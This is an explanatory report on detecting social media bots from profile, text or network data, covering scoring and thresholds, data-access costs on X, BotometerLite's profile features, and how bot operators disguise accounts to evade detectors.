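# Detecting social bots from profile, text or network alone, and how such detectors are evaded

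## What social bots are and what a detector can see of them

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. The software may write posts, repost what others write, follow accounts or reply to strangers, and many bots do only one of these things. Since about 2010, researchers and platforms have been building bot detectors, which are programs that distinguish these accounts from those of ordinary people. Some detectors use everything available about an account, while others use only the profile, the text of the posts, or the account's connections. Detectors that use only one kind of evidence are simpler and often cheaper to run, but bot operators need to disguise less to evade them.

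Definitions of social bots differ mainly over intent. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, described a program that produces content and interacts with people on social media while imitating them and perhaps changing how they behave. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, reviewed about two dozen published definitions and objected that many of them include malice. Their own definition mentions only an account's use of automation to make, spread or collect content and to form or break relationships. That wording suits detection better, because automation leaves much the same traces whether the bot warns of floods or tries to inflate a share price.

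Many bots are harmless. Ng and Carley found one in their data, @CoronaUpdateBot, that posted public health information during the pandemic. Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, launched a bot named CommentRobot that uses a large language model to comment on users' posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) reports that posts with such comments drew more engagement from other people. Ferrara and colleagues describe harmful bots that smeared candidates in the 2010 US midterm elections with thousands of tweets linking to fake news sites. In another case, bots faked a lively discussion of a company named Cynk, trading algorithms picked it up, and the company's market value rose 200-fold to $5 billion before trading stopped. Well-intentioned bots can do harm too. After the Boston Marathon bombing, bots that automatically retweeted news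 also spread false accusations.

Most detection research focuses on malicious bots that pose as people because, as Cresci (2020) explains in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, a news bot that doesn't try to look human is easy to find.

### Where the line blurs

Many accounts are run partly by a person and partly by software. Researchers call them cyborgs but haven't agreed on how much automation makes an account one. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) ask whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets with an ordinary tool such as Tweetdeck, or a news organisation like the BBC whose account posts automatically with occasional human oversight. They also describe volunteers in the 2017 British general election who, for a few weeks, let software send some of the messages from their real profiles, which had real histories, to support a political cause. Journalists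 often call sockpuppets bots too, although a sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand.

Most detectors learn from accounts that people have already labelled "bot" or "human", but two careful labellers can disagree about a cyborg without either making a mistake. This ambiguity also makes estimates of the share of bots hard to compare. Ng and Carley put the share at about 20% on average across seven events on Twitter, and at 43% in the data on the US elections. They used an algorithm named BotHunter to label the accounts, so their figures depend on where it sets the boundary between bot and human.

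### One account, three facets

In this report, a *facet* is one kind of evidence about an account: profile, text or network. A *single-facet detector* uses only one facet. The table shows what each facet would contain for Jo Harbour, an invented account that is 120 days old.

| Facet | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Profile | Name and handle; the bio "Coffee, dogs, honest politics"; a photograph; the creation date; 5,520 posts; 212 followers; 1,940 accounts followed |
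| Text | "Why is nobody talking about the port deal?" / "Morning all, coffee first" / "The port deal will cost every family here. Share this" / "Ask your councillor who profits from the port deal" |
| Network | Which 212 accounts follow Jo and which 1,940 Jo follows; 150 of the followers also follow one another and have few links to anyone else |

Each row is a little suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Jo posts 46 times a day and follows nine accounts for every one that follows back, as do some bots and some retired enthusiasts. Three in four of Jo's posts push one message, but a campaigner's posts would too. The cluster of followers could be fake accounts run by one owner or members of a residents' association. Someone with all three rows would start to form a view of whether Jo is a bot, but a profile-only detector has no information about the port deal, and a text-only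 detector lacks the account's age.

The profile gives the number of followers an account has, while the network facet gives their identities and the links among them. Together, these identities and links form the follow graph, in which accounts are points and follows or friendships are lines. Two accounts with 212 followers each have the same follower count in their profiles but may sit in completely different parts of the graph.

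Follower counts and posting rates describe behaviour, but they are classed as profile data because platforms supply the totals behind them in the profile record. X's *User object*, an older reference page for developers, lists the number of posts, followers and accounts followed in the same record as the name, bio and creation date. Mastodon's record does the same, and adds a field in which an account can declare itself a bot. Dividing the number of posts by the account's age gives a posting rate without reading any posts. Together, these fields and counts are the *profile metadata*. As Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Bots*, Twitter also attached a copy of the record to every tweet. The copy showed the profile as it stood when the tweet was collected.

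A rate calculated this way is an average over the account's lifetime. Jo's 46 posts a day could reflect steady posting or one month of very heavy posting after a long silence, and you could tell which only from the dates of the posts.

An outsider can, at least in principle, collect an account's profile, text and network data. Platforms also hold data that academic researchers don't get to see, and Gorwa and Guilbeault mention IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints.

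### From evidence to a score, and from a score to a decision

A detector first converts an account's record into numbers called *features*, such as posts per day, the length of the user name and the share of posts that contain a link. A classifier, which is a model fitted to accounts with known labels, then combines the features into a score. Early versions of Botometer, a public tool for Twitter that many studies have used, fed more than 1,000 features, drawn from all three facets and from the timing of posts, into a random forest. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which classifies the account using a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. The score was the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot, so an account classified that way by 71 of 100 trees scored 0.71.

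That raw score only ranks the account against others. It does not mean a 71% chance that the account is a bot, though Yang and colleagues, who built the tool, found that users very commonly read it that way. A later version added a calibration step, which fits a curve to the classifier's outputs so that they can serve as probabilities. This changes the scores but not their order. Even a calibrated score reflects the mix of bots and people in the training data, and bots are usually rarer on real platforms.

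To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every account above it as a bot. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the pandemic, the most common threshold in the literature is 0.5. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, report thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on a scale that runs to 5. Two studies can therefore run the same tool on the same accounts and publish quite different numbers of bots.

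An invented test makes the consequences visible. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots.

| Score | Bots | Genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 60 | 9 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 15 | 180 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 5 | 675 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the accounts in the top two rows, which are 80 bots and 45 genuine accounts. *Recall* is the share of bots that it flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Genuine accounts outnumber bots nine to one, so more than a third of the flagged accounts are genuine even though the detector flags only 5% of genuine accounts.

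Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false positive rate to 1% and increases precision to 87%, but it lowers recall to 60%. The better threshold depends on what happens to flagged accounts. Ferrara and colleagues call false positives the worst kind of error for a platform, which would rather miss a bot than suspend a real customer. A researcher who only wants to clean a dataset may prefer to discard some human accounts along with the bots. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare whole distributions of scores where they can, and to try several thresholds if they have to pick one.

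*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine account. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If a pair in the same row counts as half, the bot scores higher in 84,352.5 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, and papers report it very often, but it doesn't show how many real people a detector will flag at the threshold someone uses in practice.

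### From rules to language models

Scores of this kind grew out of simpler methods, including hand-written rules. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists early rules that flag an account if it posts very fast, is new and follows far more accounts than follow it, repeats itself, or sits in a tight cluster. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules based on activity reached at most about 70% accuracy. Supervised classifiers, which learn weights from examples instead of using fixed cut-offs, were also in use from the earliest days, and rule-based systems were always scarce, according to Cresci, who sorted more than 230 published detectors by method. Neural networks later learned the features as well, from raw text and from the graph. From about 2012, some researchers looked for groups of accounts that act in step instead of judging accounts one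 by one. Language models were later used both to write bots' posts and to help detect them. Wang and colleagues' own system combines profile, behaviour and text, and correctly classifies 98.46% and 97.50% of accounts on two public collections that include bots driven by language models.

### The evasion problem

Each of these methods has an opponent, the *operator*, who is the person or group that runs the bots. Operators want their bots to stay undetected, and they react to detection. Cresci describes successive waves of Twitter bots. The earliest had bare profiles and few connections. Bots in the second wave had fuller profiles and followed one another. A classifier designed for the second wave worked well on it but failed to catch a third, which appeared from 2016 onwards. Platforms removed about 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. Human judges also did worse on the newer bots,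 recognising them 24% of the time, compared with 91% for the older ones.

The operator wants a version of the account that scores below the detector's threshold and still does its job, with as little money, time and effect lost as possible. The operator controls only some of the detector's inputs. They can change the account's name, bio and posts in a minute, but they can't change its creation date, and the follower list depends partly on other people's decisions.

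The operator normally doesn't see the score either, only the outcome, which is a suspension or a drop in how many people the posts reach. Karami and colleagues treat such penalties as deterrents aimed at the people who make bots. They found that most of Twitter's measures against health misinformation could keep bots and their activity down for years, while human users may hardly have responded. This is encouraging, but the count of detected bots falls whether operators give up or learn to hide.

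A bot's job also determines how much it has to post. A fake follower only has to raise someone's follower count, so it need not write anything. Jo has to talk about the port deal to a lot of people. Going from 46 posts a day to three would make the posting rate look ordinary but cut the campaign's output by more than nine-tenths. Ferrara and colleagues expected the race between bots and detectors to end only when detection makes deception expensive enough, and a detector can contribute to that even when it catches few bots outright.

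Cresci remarks that systems which analyse a single facet are typically easier to game. He offers no measurement of this, but it makes sense because the operator can leave everything outside that facet unchanged. How much easier depends on how hard that facet is to fake and how much the operator knows.

An operator who knows only that a platform judges accounts by their profiles has to guess which fields count and where the threshold lies. The safe course is to make the whole profile look ordinary, though some of that effort will be wasted. An operator who has the exact model, with its features, weights and threshold, can calculate a planned account's score in advance and make only the easiest change that passes. A detector with a public score page falls somewhere between these cases, because operators can learn more from it than from one whose only visible output is a suspension.

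Defenders should probably assume that operators know whether a detector uses profile, text or network data, since published papers list the features their detectors use and operators can compare the accounts they lose with the ones they keep. The exact model is easier to keep secret, and retraining it makes a stolen copy outdated. Retraining helps much less against an operator who has made every profile look like a real person's, because that disguise doesn't depend on the details of one model.

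## Choosing a facet: what each costs to collect, label and run

A facet that resists disguise is useful only to a defender who can obtain it. A platform already stores all three facets of every account, but outsiders have to request them through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs retrieve data from the platform. Platforms limit how fast those programs can make requests, and some now charge for every record. For a researcher or a small company, these limits and prices often determine the choice of facet before accuracy is considered.

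### A million accounts in 2019

Under Twitter's 2019 limits, profiles were much faster to collect than tweets. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, compared Botometer with a detector that reads only the profile. Botometer needed an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent mentions of it by other users. With one API key, the credential that identifies a program to the platform, it could collect these for 43,200 accounts a day. The same key could look up 8.6 million profiles a day. A million accounts would therefore take about 23 days with Botometer and under three hours with the profile detector, with nearly all of that time spent waiting for Twitter rather than computing.

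Each tweet included a copy of the poster's profile, which sometimes made even those lookups unnecessary. A researcher with an archive of old tweets could use it to score the accounts that posted them, including accounts that had since disappeared. Yang and colleagues timed the scoring on a desktop machine with 8 GB of memory. It took about a ten-thousandth of a second per tweet, a rate of almost 900 million tweets a day. Twitter's entire public stream carried about 500 million a day at the time. They ran the test offline, so the timing excludes the delivery of the tweets.

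Network data came far more slowly. According to X's *Rate limits*, the older standard API accepted 15 requests for follower lists every 15 minutes, and each request returned at most 5,000 follower IDs. At one account a minute, collecting the follower lists of a million accounts would take 694 days, or longer if any had more than 5,000 followers. A single profile request, by contrast, could cover 100 accounts.

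An account's own list is also only part of the data needed. Jo Harbour, the invented account from the previous section, looked suspicious because 150 of its 212 followers also followed one another. Jo's follower list doesn't show those links, so an outsider would have to fetch the connections of all 212 followers, which takes about three and a half hours at one request a minute. The platform already stores these links to fill people's feeds, so it can look them up in its own database.

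### The same million in 2026

Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). It then sold monthly plans, mainly at $200 and $5,000. It later switched to charging by the record (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In July 2026 X charged $0.01 for a profile, $0.005 for a post and $0.01 for each entry in a list of followers or followed accounts.

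The table applies those prices to a million accounts. The last row assumes every account has as many connections as Jo, who has 212 followers and follows 1,940 accounts.

| Data for a million accounts | Time under the old API | Time in 2026 | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | Under 3 hours | Under 3 hours | $10,000 |
| 200 recent posts each | About 23 days, with mentions | 67 months | $1 million |
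| Lists of followers and followed accounts | About 694 days | About 69 days | $21.5 million |

The speed limits behind the first and last rows come from TweetScout's *X (Twitter) API Rate Limits in 2026* (2026), a vendor's copy of X's tables. Profile lookups are as fast as they were in 2019 for a program that signs in on behalf of a user. A program that uses only its own credentials gets a third of that rate and would need a little over eight hours. X allows follower-list requests 20 times as often as under the old API, though each returns at most 1,000 entries. Money is now the obstacle to collecting the network. The $21.5 million is a rough upper figure, since X normally doesn't charge twice for the same record on the same day and many lists overlap.

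The obstacle to collecting text is X's monthly cap on post reads. The cap is 3 million for pay-per-use customers, although another X page, *How billing works*, lists it as 2 million. At 200 posts per account, 3 million posts cover 15,000 accounts. Anyone who wants more has to negotiate an Enterprise plan. The cap also rules out monitoring the whole platform live, because 3 million posts is less than nine minutes of the 2019 public stream.

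The switch to pay-per-use didn't make posts cheaper. *X/Twitter*, an assessment of access to the platform by the research lab NetLab UFRJ, records that the old $5,000 plan allowed a million posts a month, which is also half a cent per post. The lab thinks the new scheme may be more burdensome for some uses.

Few outsiders need to check a million accounts. For a sample of 10,000, the profiles cost $100 and 40 posts from each account cost $2,000, which many research projects could afford. The connections would still cost about $215,000 at Jo's numbers. A researcher on the smaller budget can use either profiles or text, but can analyze the networks of only a few hundred accounts at most.

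An old profile detector may also need changes before it can run on current data. The 2019 detector read whether an account had kept the default theme and whether it used a background image, but X's *Integration Guide* lists neither field.

### Free access for researchers, and what became of Botometer

Researchers studying risks in the European Union may be able to avoid these prices. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, they can ask the largest platforms for publicly accessible data (Article 40(12)) or apply to a national regulator for the platforms' non-public data (Article 40(4)). The European Commission (2025) lists the conditions for getting public data, which include disclosing funding, being able to protect personal data and being independent of commercial interests, so a company that sells bot detection would presumably not qualify.

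X made the public route hard to use. Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) examines the European Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researcher access. For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it was accepting 4.7%. The Commission decided that access must be free and that X may not forbid qualified researchers from scraping public pages with their own programs. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027.

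One group got its data sooner by going to court. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International API access without a quota until the end of June, for a study of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) describe the case from the winning side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The court accepted that looking for coordinated fake accounts around an election is research into the kind of risk the law covers, which should help other bot researchers. On those terms, collecting a million accounts' posts would cost nothing and the monthly cap would no longer apply. But Alvarado Rincón and colleagues warn that the limits of "publicly available data" remain unsettled, which could matter for follower lists if a platform doesn't show them in full to every visitor.

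The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, and Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that nobody had yet obtained any. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team explains that it applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and was refused in February, having failed on five of seven points. Anyone planning a detector that uses sign-in records or IP addresses could wait just as long and still get no data.

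Botometer needed a lot of free Twitter data, and it had to change how it worked when it lost that access. In 2022, *Botometer 101*, by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, recommended it to social scientists as a tool that had run for seven years without a major outage. At the time, it fetched an account's data from Twitter on demand. Its successor, Botometer X, instead looks up stored scores based on data from before June 2023, according to *botometer*, the software notes of OSoMe, the Indiana University group that maintains it. The stored scores come from BotometerLite, the profile-only model of 2019. Users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to the university's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*. Jo Harbour's account is 120 days old, so it has no stored score.

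### Computing

A profile detector scores each account separately and can then discard the record. At the speed measured in 2019, a million accounts take about a minute and a half. Text takes more computation because a language model has to process every post. At an assumed 1,000 posts a second, 40 posts from each of a million accounts would take 11 hours, though the work is easy to divide among several machines.

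The work of a network detector is harder to divide up, because the result for one account depends on others. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *TwiBot-22*, where they built a test collection of a million Twitter accounts. Together with the accounts' posts, hashtags and lists, these formed a graph of about 93 million points and 170 million links. They rebuilt 35 published detectors to run on the collection, and six failed because of its size. Four of the six used the graph, and one of those, which had done very well on a smaller collection, ran out of memory. They conclude that graph-based methods need significantly more computing power and time than methods based on account features.

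Detectors that don't use graphs can have the same trouble. One of the six looks for accounts that share long sequences of actions, so it has to compare accounts with each other, and a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Several graph neural networks, which classify an account by combining its own features with those of its neighbours, did run on the full collection. A network detector can therefore handle a million accounts, but a large platform has hundreds of times as many, and someone choosing a network detector should test it at full size before relying on it.

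### Labels

Labelling an account by hand takes the same effort whichever facet the detector will use, but existing labels are much easier to reuse with profiles. Yang and colleagues assembled 14 collections with 137,520 labelled accounts, mostly from earlier studies, and could train on the profiles. Feng and colleagues found that only two of the 18 collections in the best-known public repository included the follow graph. They tested detectors on nine collections, and five of those contained no tweets.

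Researchers often can't fill these gaps later. X returns an error for a suspended account, so outsiders can't retrieve its posts or connections. Bots are presumably suspended more often than people, so a researcher who goes back for the missing data will tend to lose bots, which were the hardest accounts to find.

Labelling new accounts takes a lot of work. Feng and colleagues had five experts judge each of 1,000 accounts. Doing the same for their whole collection would have taken 5 million judgements, or about 40 working years at a minute each. Instead, they trained classifiers on the expert-labelled accounts, added hand-written rules, and combined the results to label the remaining accounts. On accounts held back for checking, these labels matched the experts' majority vote 90.5% of the time. Some of the rules and classifiers use profile fields, so a profile detector tested against these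 labels may partly reproduce how they were made.

Researchers have obtained labelled bots more cheaply by buying fake followers, setting up decoy accounts to attract spammers, and taking bots from a public directory where their owners list them. These labels are fairly certain, but each source supplies only one sort of bot.

### New accounts, languages and privacy

On the day an account is created, only its profile exists. The profile may have a name, bio and photograph, but its counts are close to zero, and rates based on them mean little. Someone who posts three times in their first two hours, for example, has a rate of 36 posts a day, not far below Jo's 46.

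A text detector has to wait for posts. Feng and colleagues collected 40 per user for stable results, following earlier research. Jo would post that many within a day, but a person who posts twice a week would need 20 weeks, and a fake follower that never posts would never reach 40. The wait for network evidence depends on other people. A new account can follow hundreds of others in an afternoon, but it may take months to attract followers. Genuine new users also have few followers.

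Text is also the facet that depends most on language. A detector trained on English posts needs retraining, or a multilingual model, before anyone should trust it on Portuguese posts. Counts and connections don't need translation, but some profile features do depend on language. A profile detector that uses the bio has the same problem as a text detector, and one that scores how natural a user name looks may have learned the letter patterns of the languages most common in its training data.

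The facets also differ in privacy. A profile is a short record that its owner wrote for strangers to see. Posts may reveal someone's health, religion or politics, especially when a researcher gathers hundreds of them. Network data includes people whom nobody suspects, and Jo's two lists name up to 2,152 other accounts. This matters under Article 40, which limits researchers to data that is necessary and proportionate for their project. The Berlin court accepted a request for public data covering the three months on either side of an election. A request for the connections of everyone who follows a suspect would probably need a stronger justification.

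### Matching the facet to the task

The profile has the advantage on most of these costs, and outsiders usually start with it. The main exception is a platform searching its own accounts, because it already holds the network data. Text suits smaller studies in a known language, or archives that kept little besides the posts.

| Task | Facet to start with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Screening accounts at sign-up | Profile | Nothing else exists yet. The counts are near zero, so check again after a few weeks. |
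| Scoring authors in archived data | Profile, if the archive kept it; otherwise text | Needs no new requests and covers accounts that have since disappeared. |
| Filtering a live stream | Profile | Needs one record per author, with no history of posts, and scoring is almost instant. |
| Platform-wide sweep by the platform | Network | The platform already holds the graph and pays only for computing. |
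| Platform-wide sweep by an outsider | Profile | Costs $10,000 per million accounts on X, against $1 million for 200 posts from each. |
| Study of one campaign in one language | Text | A few thousand accounts fit under X's monthly cap, and the posts show what the campaign is pushing. |

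## Detecting bots from the profile alone, and how profiles are disguised

BotometerLite, the profile-only detector that Yang and colleagues built in 2019, turns an account's record into 20 numbers and passes them to a random forest of 100 trees. The list of features is short enough to check each one and see what the detector relies on and what an operator can change.

### Twenty numbers from one record

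The table lists the features, with the values for Jo Harbour where the invented record supplies them.

| Kind | Features | Jo Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Totals (5) | Posts, followers, accounts followed, likes given, and lists on which other users have put the account | 5,520 posts; 212 followers; 1,940 followed |
| Growth rates (5) | Each total divided by the account's age in hours | 1.9 posts, 0.07 followers and 0.67 follows per hour |
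| Ratio (1) | Followers divided by accounts followed | 0.11 |
| Names and bio (6) | Length, digits and likelihood of the handle; length and digits of the display name; length of the bio | Display name of 10 characters, no digits; bio of 29 characters |
| Settings (3) | Default theme, background image, verification badge | Unknown |

The growth rates distinguish Jo from someone who took ten years to write 5,520 posts. For a record copied from an archived tweet, the detector uses the account's age when the tweet was posted.

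Yang and colleagues left account age off the list after finding that it made the detector less accurate. Their labelled accounts came from collections made in different years, so an account's age partly reflected when a researcher had gathered it. Age still has some influence through the growth rates.

They used SHAP, which splits an account's score into a contribution from each feature, to see what the forest had learned. Many followers, many likes and a verification badge pushed the score towards "human". A long handle, following many accounts and adding them quickly pushed it towards "bot". The features also interacted. Few likes usually pushed the score towards "bot", but less so if the account was gaining followers fast.

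### Scoring a name by its letter pairs

The likelihood of the handle is the only feature that takes more than counting or division to compute. It builds on Beskow and Carley's (2018) observation, in *Its All in a Name*, that many of the bots that had attacked a research lab and harassed journalists in Yemen had handles of 15 random letters and digits. Beskow and Carley trained a classifier that distinguished such handles from ordinary ones with 99.6% accuracy.

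Yang and colleagues turned the idea into a single score, the likelihood of a handle. Twitter handles can use 63 characters (lowercase and capital letters, digits and the underscore), which form 63 × 63 = 3,969 possible pairs. The researchers measured how common each pair was in more than 2 million handles. A handle's likelihood is the geometric mean of its pairs' frequencies, calculated by multiplying the *n* frequencies together and taking the *n*th root. Without the root, every extra character would lower the score.

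Here is the calculation for two short handles, with invented frequencies per 10,000 pairs.

| Handle | Frequency of each pair | Product | Sixth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | ha 60, ar 100, rb 8, bo 30, ou 40, ur 35 | 2.02 billion | 35.5 |
| Kq7xV2b | Kq 0.1, q7 0.2, 7x 0.5, xV 0.1, V2 0.2, 2b 1 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |

The ordinary name scores about 150 times higher, even though it contains one fairly rare pair, "rb".

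A random handle is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Beskow and Carley ran their classifier on 433 million tweets and found 1.7 million accounts with random handles. They estimated that it mistakes a real word for a random string about 1% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often it mistakes a person for a bot. When they checked 100 of the accounts for bots, five were suspended, eight had disappeared, and the other 87 seemed automated.

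English was the most common language, followed by Japanese and Arabic. The seven languages that made up 99% of the tweets did not include French, Spanish, German, Portuguese or Italian. One possible explanation is that sign-up software invents a handle when a new user's name has no Latin letters. If so, the feature would also count against ordinary people who never changed the handle they were given.

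### Training on less data

Yang and colleagues had eight labelled collections for training, but the profiles labelled as bots differed from one collection to another. When they trained a random forest on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC sometimes fell below 0.5, meaning the forest tended to rate people as more bot-like than bots.

They therefore trained a forest on every usable combination of the eight collections. Of the 255 possible combinations, seven contain only bots and one contains only people, which leaves 247. They ranked the forests on six tests. One was cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a fifth of the training accounts for testing. Four used collections that were never used for training, and the last measured agreement with the full version of Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They then multiplied each forest's six ranks together and chose the forest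 with the lowest product.

The winner used five of the eight collections, or about 18,500 of 67,800 accounts. The three it left out were the oldest collection, bots that promoted scam sites, and purchased fake followers. In cross-validation it reached an AUC of 0.98. The table gives its AUC on the four unseen collections, alongside those of a forest trained on all eight and the full Botometer.

| Unseen collection | Winner | Trained on all eight | Full Botometer |
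|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Accounts active around the 2018 US midterms | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Accounts sampled by number of followers | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Italian accounts that retweeted in June 2018 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

An AUC of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing.

Both weak collections consisted of hand-labelled accounts that behaved in many different ways. The strong collections were more uniform. One contained self-declared bots, and the other contained bots that researchers had found through suspicious patterns in when accounts were created and when they tweeted. Forests trained and tested within each weak collection reached 0.84 and 0.87, so the profiles did contain useful information, but the patterns differed from those in the original training data.

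Even the scores of 0.99 are slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues used these four collections to choose the best model. The best threshold also fell from 0.48 in cross-validation to 0.32 on the unseen collections, and recall at the best threshold fell from 93% to 68%. Keeping the threshold at 0.48 would have caught even fewer bots.

They excluded another collection entirely because its 7,102 bots had been identified by how similar their timelines were, and a detector that classifies accounts one at a time can't measure coordination.

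### The case for relying on account history

Katyal (2026) argues in *Account-history features for social bot detection* that profile data should now be the main evidence, because language models have made text easy to disguise. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts, including 1,045 bots. One random forest used 24 "account-history" features, much like BotometerLite's but with age included. A second used 12 content features from the bio and a single post, such as length and the number of links and hashtags. A third used both sets.

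| Evidence | AUC | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Content | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

The AUCs come from cross-validation, and the error rates were measured on 730 held-out accounts at a threshold of 0.5. The history forest performed worst on the quarter of accounts that had posted least, but its AUC there was still 0.957.

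Katyal's own significance test found a difference between the history forest and the combined one (*p* = 0.008), although the paper calls them "statistically indistinguishable". The difference in AUC is tiny, but adding content cut the number of people wrongly flagged from 14 to 9 out of 416, which might well matter to a platform.

Katyal then simulated an operator who disguises the bots' text. In the first test, Katyal adjusted links, hashtags, mentions, capitals and punctuation in the bots' posts to match human habits, and the content forest's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In the second, Katyal replaced the bots' content values with ones drawn from real people, and the AUC dropped to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history forest's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

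That last result was certain in advance, because neither test changed any of the history forest's inputs. The collapse in the second test was also nearly certain, because a classifier can't tell bots from people if their values come from the same distribution. The same treatment would ruin a profile detector. These tests confirm that changing the text doesn't change the profile, but they can't show which of the two is harder to fake.

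The content forest was also a weak detector, because it counted surface features in a bio and one post without analysing what the words meant. Katyal acknowledges that the tests did not include a language model.

### Why those scores may not carry over

Katyal's accounts date from 2017–18. The labellers classified them by reviewing their profiles, so a profile detector may score well partly by repeating the labellers' judgement.

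The genuine accounts were also far from ordinary. The table compares them with the typical active Twitter account that Beskow and Carley measured at about the same time. The comparison is rough because it mixes different kinds of average. Katyal's follower and following figures are geometric means, calculated from the logarithms in the paper, and the ages are plain means, while Beskow and Carley's figures are medians.

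| | Katyal's genuine accounts | Katyal's bots | Typical active account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in days | 2,420 | 1,429 | 1,248 |
| Followers | 9,800 | 175 | 277 |
| Accounts followed | 406 | 18 | 294 |
| Verified | 46% | 1% | Not given |

The typical user's account is closer in age and follower count to Katyal's bots than to the genuine accounts. A detector trained to separate well-known people from obscure bots could flag many obscure people. Katyal had no labels for a second dataset and could only check that the highest-scoring accounts in a sample of 100 looked suspicious, so the false positive rate on ordinary users is unknown.

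The number of accounts followed is also an inconsistent signal. Katyal's bots followed very few accounts, whereas BotometerLite treats following many as a sign of a bot. Both patterns may be right for their own data, but a detector trained on one dataset would give misleading results on the other.

Account age was the most important feature in Katyal's combined forest. Yang and colleagues had dropped it as an artefact of how the data were collected, and a real botnet gives another reason to be cautious about it. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, found after some of them accidentally posted the model's refusals. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, which would make them older than Katyal's average genuine account. The full Botometer detected almost none of them.

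Yang and Menczer released a public dataset of such bots with manual labels in 2023, although Katyal writes that none existed. Wang and colleagues later trained on it, and their results at first seem to support Katyal, because they classified 98.5% of the accounts correctly from profile data alone, as many as with their full system, and 99% in a second collection.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how well a detector would catch a new botnet. In the first collection, all the bots belong to one network, and many of their bios mention cryptocurrency. The human accounts come from collections several years older, so a model could partly be detecting the year the data were collected. For example, Wang and colleagues' profile data include a location setting that Twitter stopped supplying in 2019. The accounts in the second collection are simulated. Profiles can clearly help a defender find more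 accounts from a known botnet, which is easier than finding the first ones.

### Who controls each signal

Katyal's stronger argument is that an account's history is harder to fake than its text. This is true of the creation date but not of every number in the profile, so it helps to sort the signals by who controls them.

| Control | Signals | How operators disguise them |
|---|---|---|
| Set at will | Name, handle, picture, bio, theme, accounts followed | Fill them in to look ordinary |
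| Bought or inflated | Followers, posts, likes, verification badge | Pay for them, or have bots supply them to one another |
| Slow to accrue | Creation date, lists made by other users | Wait, or take over an account that already has a past |

An operator can set eight of BotometerLite's 20 features just by editing the profile page. These are the theme, the background image and everything about the names and bio. The operator also decides how much a bot posts, likes and follows. Katyal's forest relied heavily on such choices. After account age, its most important features were the number of accounts followed, the rate of following and the ratio of posts to likes.

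Simple profile signals can still help detect bots whose operators are careless. In Katyal's data, 60% of the bots had kept the default theme, compared with 22% of the genuine accounts. But bots were slightly more likely than people to have a bio (89% against 86%), so checking only whether the bio was empty would be almost useless for telling them apart.

### Generated faces

BotometerLite does not use the profile picture. A reverse image search may expose a bot that uses a stolen photograph by finding the original, but a face produced by an image generator has no original to find.

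Two studies estimated how common such faces were on Twitter. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 15 million profile pictures from March 2023 and identified 7,723 (0.052%) as generated. The accounts that used them tended to be newer, had fewer followers and were suspended more often, and many had been created in bulk shortly before. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024) put the lower bound at 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts, or about 10,000 accounts a day.

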